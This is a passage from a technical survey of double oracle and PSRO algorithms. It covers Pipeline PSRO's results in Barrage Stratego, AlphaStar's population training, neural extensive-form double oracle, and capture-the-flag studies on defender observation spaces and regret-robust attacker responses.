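Starting from rock, the method adds paper and then scissors. It next trains a response for rock against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns 0.5 against this mixture and the fourth move earns 0.4, so the method adds nothing. The same happens when it trains responses for paper and for scissors, so it stops without finding the fourth move. Ordinary double oracle would find it, because the fourth move earns 0.4 against an even mixture of all three and the other moves earn 0.

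Pipeline PSRO still trains each policy against the equilibrium mixture of all earlier policies, but it starts training later policies before the earlier ones are finished. Finished policies stay fixed while several others train at the same time. When the earliest policy still in training stops improving, it joins the finished policies and a new one starts training.

Only the lowest policy in training can be marked as finished, and its opponents no longer change. With exact responses, Pipeline PSRO therefore adds the same kind of strategy as double oracle and has the same guarantee. Training more policies at once should give a less than proportional speed-up, because the upper ones train against opponents that are still changing. In Leduc poker, with three policies training at once, Pipeline PSRO reached a gap of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler method that trains all three against the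 same finished policies.

The main test of Pipeline PSRO was Barrage Stratego, a board game in which each player has eight pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. Its game tree has roughly 10⁵⁰ nodes. After 820,000 training games, Pipeline PSRO beat all existing programs for the game.

| Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Asmodeus | 81% |
| Celsius | 70% |
| Vixen | 69% |
| Celsius1.1 | 65% |

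The average was 71%, but these opponents were weak. McAleer and colleagues write that existing programs could not beat even intermediate human players. Each new response earned less against the population as training went on. We would expect this near equilibrium, but it would also happen if training became less able to find weaknesses.

### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, also trained a population of policies against one another. *XDO* classifies it as a PSRO-based method, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a league of agents with learned best responses. According to McAleer and colleagues, it beat top human players by combining population training with self-play, in which a policy trains against itself.

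In self-play, unlike in double oracle, the opponent changes whenever the learner does. This avoids training a full response to a fixed mixture, but self-play may not converge even in rock-paper-scissors. AlphaStar is not guaranteed to approach equilibrium, so its results are evidence that it plays well against people, but not that its equilibrium gap is small.

### Mixing learned policies during a game

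*XDO* also introduces a neural form of Extensive-Form Double Oracle, which lets players switch between learned policies during a game. At each decision in the restricted game, a player chooses which stored policy to use for the next action. Neural fictitious self-play solves the restricted game, and reinforcement learning then trains a new response to the solution.

The number of options at each decision equals the number of stored policies, however many actions the original game has. The method therefore works even when actions are continuous. But the number of options grows as the algorithm runs, and the restricted game could eventually become harder to solve than the original.

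In a version of Leduc poker with 20 copies of every move, the method reached a smaller gap than both PSRO and neural fictitious self-play after the same number of games. Its lead was smaller than the exact version's lead in earlier tests, because solving the restricted games took up much of the training.

The second test was a game in which two players repeatedly adjust the inputs of a complicated function, one to raise its value and the other to lower it. Computing the exact gap is infeasible in this game, so the experimenters trained a new opponent against each solution until it stopped improving and recorded its winnings. These opponents won less against the method's solutions than against PSRO's, with both 2-dimensional and 16-dimensional actions. Their winnings are only a lower bound on the gap, so they don't establish how close the solutions were to equilibrium.

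### Choosing what defenders can see

A learned oracle can search any set of strategies that a program can generate and a simulator can score. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for example, uses large language models to generate policies. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) keeps the defenders' policy fixed and chooses which parts of the map each defender can see.

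The attackers try to reach flags on a network, and the defenders try to intercept them. The defenders follow a simple rule, such as moving towards the nearest attacker. A defender who cannot see part of the map cannot go there or react to attackers in it, so hiding the right places can make a defender guard a narrow passage instead of chasing attackers. A pure strategy for the defence assigns each defender a visible area. With two defenders and 100 locations, there are up to 2²⁰⁰ such strategies, or about 10⁶⁰.

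The attackers have only three routing policies, so their oracle tries all three. The defence's oracle is a neural network that hides one location at a time and learns from the number of flags captured in simulated games. Each iteration trains it from scratch for up to a million steps. The algorithm stops when the value of the restricted game barely changes and the attackers add no new policy.

In a 12-location example with one attacker, one defender and one flag, the attacker always captures the flag if the defender can see everything. The first learned restriction on what the defender sees stops an attacker who avoids defenders, but not one who takes the shortest path, so the value stays at 1 capture. The second does the reverse, and mixing the two lowers the value to 0.5. Later restrictions stop both routes, and the value falls to 0. Two of the learned restrictions rely on the defender's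 rule of standing still when no attacker is in view, so hiding the attacker at the right moment keeps the defender in a better position.

Frost and colleagues also tested larger street networks with two attackers and two defenders. The table gives the mean number of captures over ten starting positions.

| Defenders' rule and map | Full view | Random restrictions | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
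| Chase, 100 locations | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Patrol, 100 locations | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Patrol, 200 locations | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

Because the attackers' oracle is exact, the defence's result holds against all three attack policies, apart from errors in the simulated payoffs, but it may not hold against other policies. The defence's oracle is not guaranteed to find the best response. When the defence did not improve from some starting positions, Frost and colleagues could not always tell whether no better restriction existed or the oracle had missed it. This doubt does not apply to the 12-location result, because no defence can do better than zero captures.

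### When the odds of hidden information can change

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies a version of capture-the-flag in which only the defenders know where the flag is and can adapt to its location. The usual solution assumes that both sides know the probability of each location. If the defenders can influence where the flag goes, attackers who rely on those probabilities may do badly.

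Their alternative uses regret, which here means the difference between what the attackers earn and what they could have earned had they known the location. This differs from its meaning in no-regret learning. The attackers minimise their worst expected regret over a range of possible probabilities. A location whose original probability is below a threshold must stay within that threshold, but the other locations can share the remaining probability in any way. For example, if the original probabilities are 0.10 for the left, 0.35 for the right and 0.55 for the middle, and the threshold is 0.15, the left can have any probability up to 0.15 and the right and middle can split the rest freely.

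The defenders still minimise the attackers' payoff, so the two sides no longer have exactly opposite goals, and a linear program cannot solve the restricted game. Aggarwal and How prove that a double oracle algorithm still ends at an equilibrium of this new kind if the strategy sets are finite and the algorithm solves every restricted game and computes every best response exactly. As in the original proof, every iteration except the last adds a missing strategy.

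The proof also requires the algorithm to measure regret against the best strategy in the full game. Suppose the strategies found so far capture a flag on the left at most half the time, but an undiscovered one always captures it. If regret is measured against only the known strategies, a policy that succeeds half the time has no regret on the left. The restricted solution may then ignore the left, and the algorithm can stop before it has solved the full game. The learned version measures regret this way to avoid training a separate best response for every location, so it loses the guarantee.

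The experiment tested only the attackers' response to defenders with a fixed strategy, not the full algorithm. Three attackers faced two defenders on a map with three corridors, with the probabilities given above. Aggarwal and How repeated the training 24 times against each of three mixed strategies for the defenders and compared four kinds of response.

Against all three defences, the new response had lower worst-case regret than one trained on the original probabilities. The differences were 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where a capture is worth 1 and a failure −1, equivalent to 7 to 9 percentage points in the capture rate. The two responses' average payoffs did not clearly differ. The new response also had lower regret than one that ignores the probabilities, but the difference was clear against only two of the defences. In one run the paper describes in detail, the response that ignores the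 probabilities spent most of its training on the unlikely left flag.

The fourth response maximises the worst expected payoff, instead of minimising regret, over the same range of probabilities. In the experiment, its worst-case regret was not clearly different from that of the new response. This suggests that most of the benefit came from preparing for a sensible range of probabilities, and that the choice between regret and payoff mattered less on this map.
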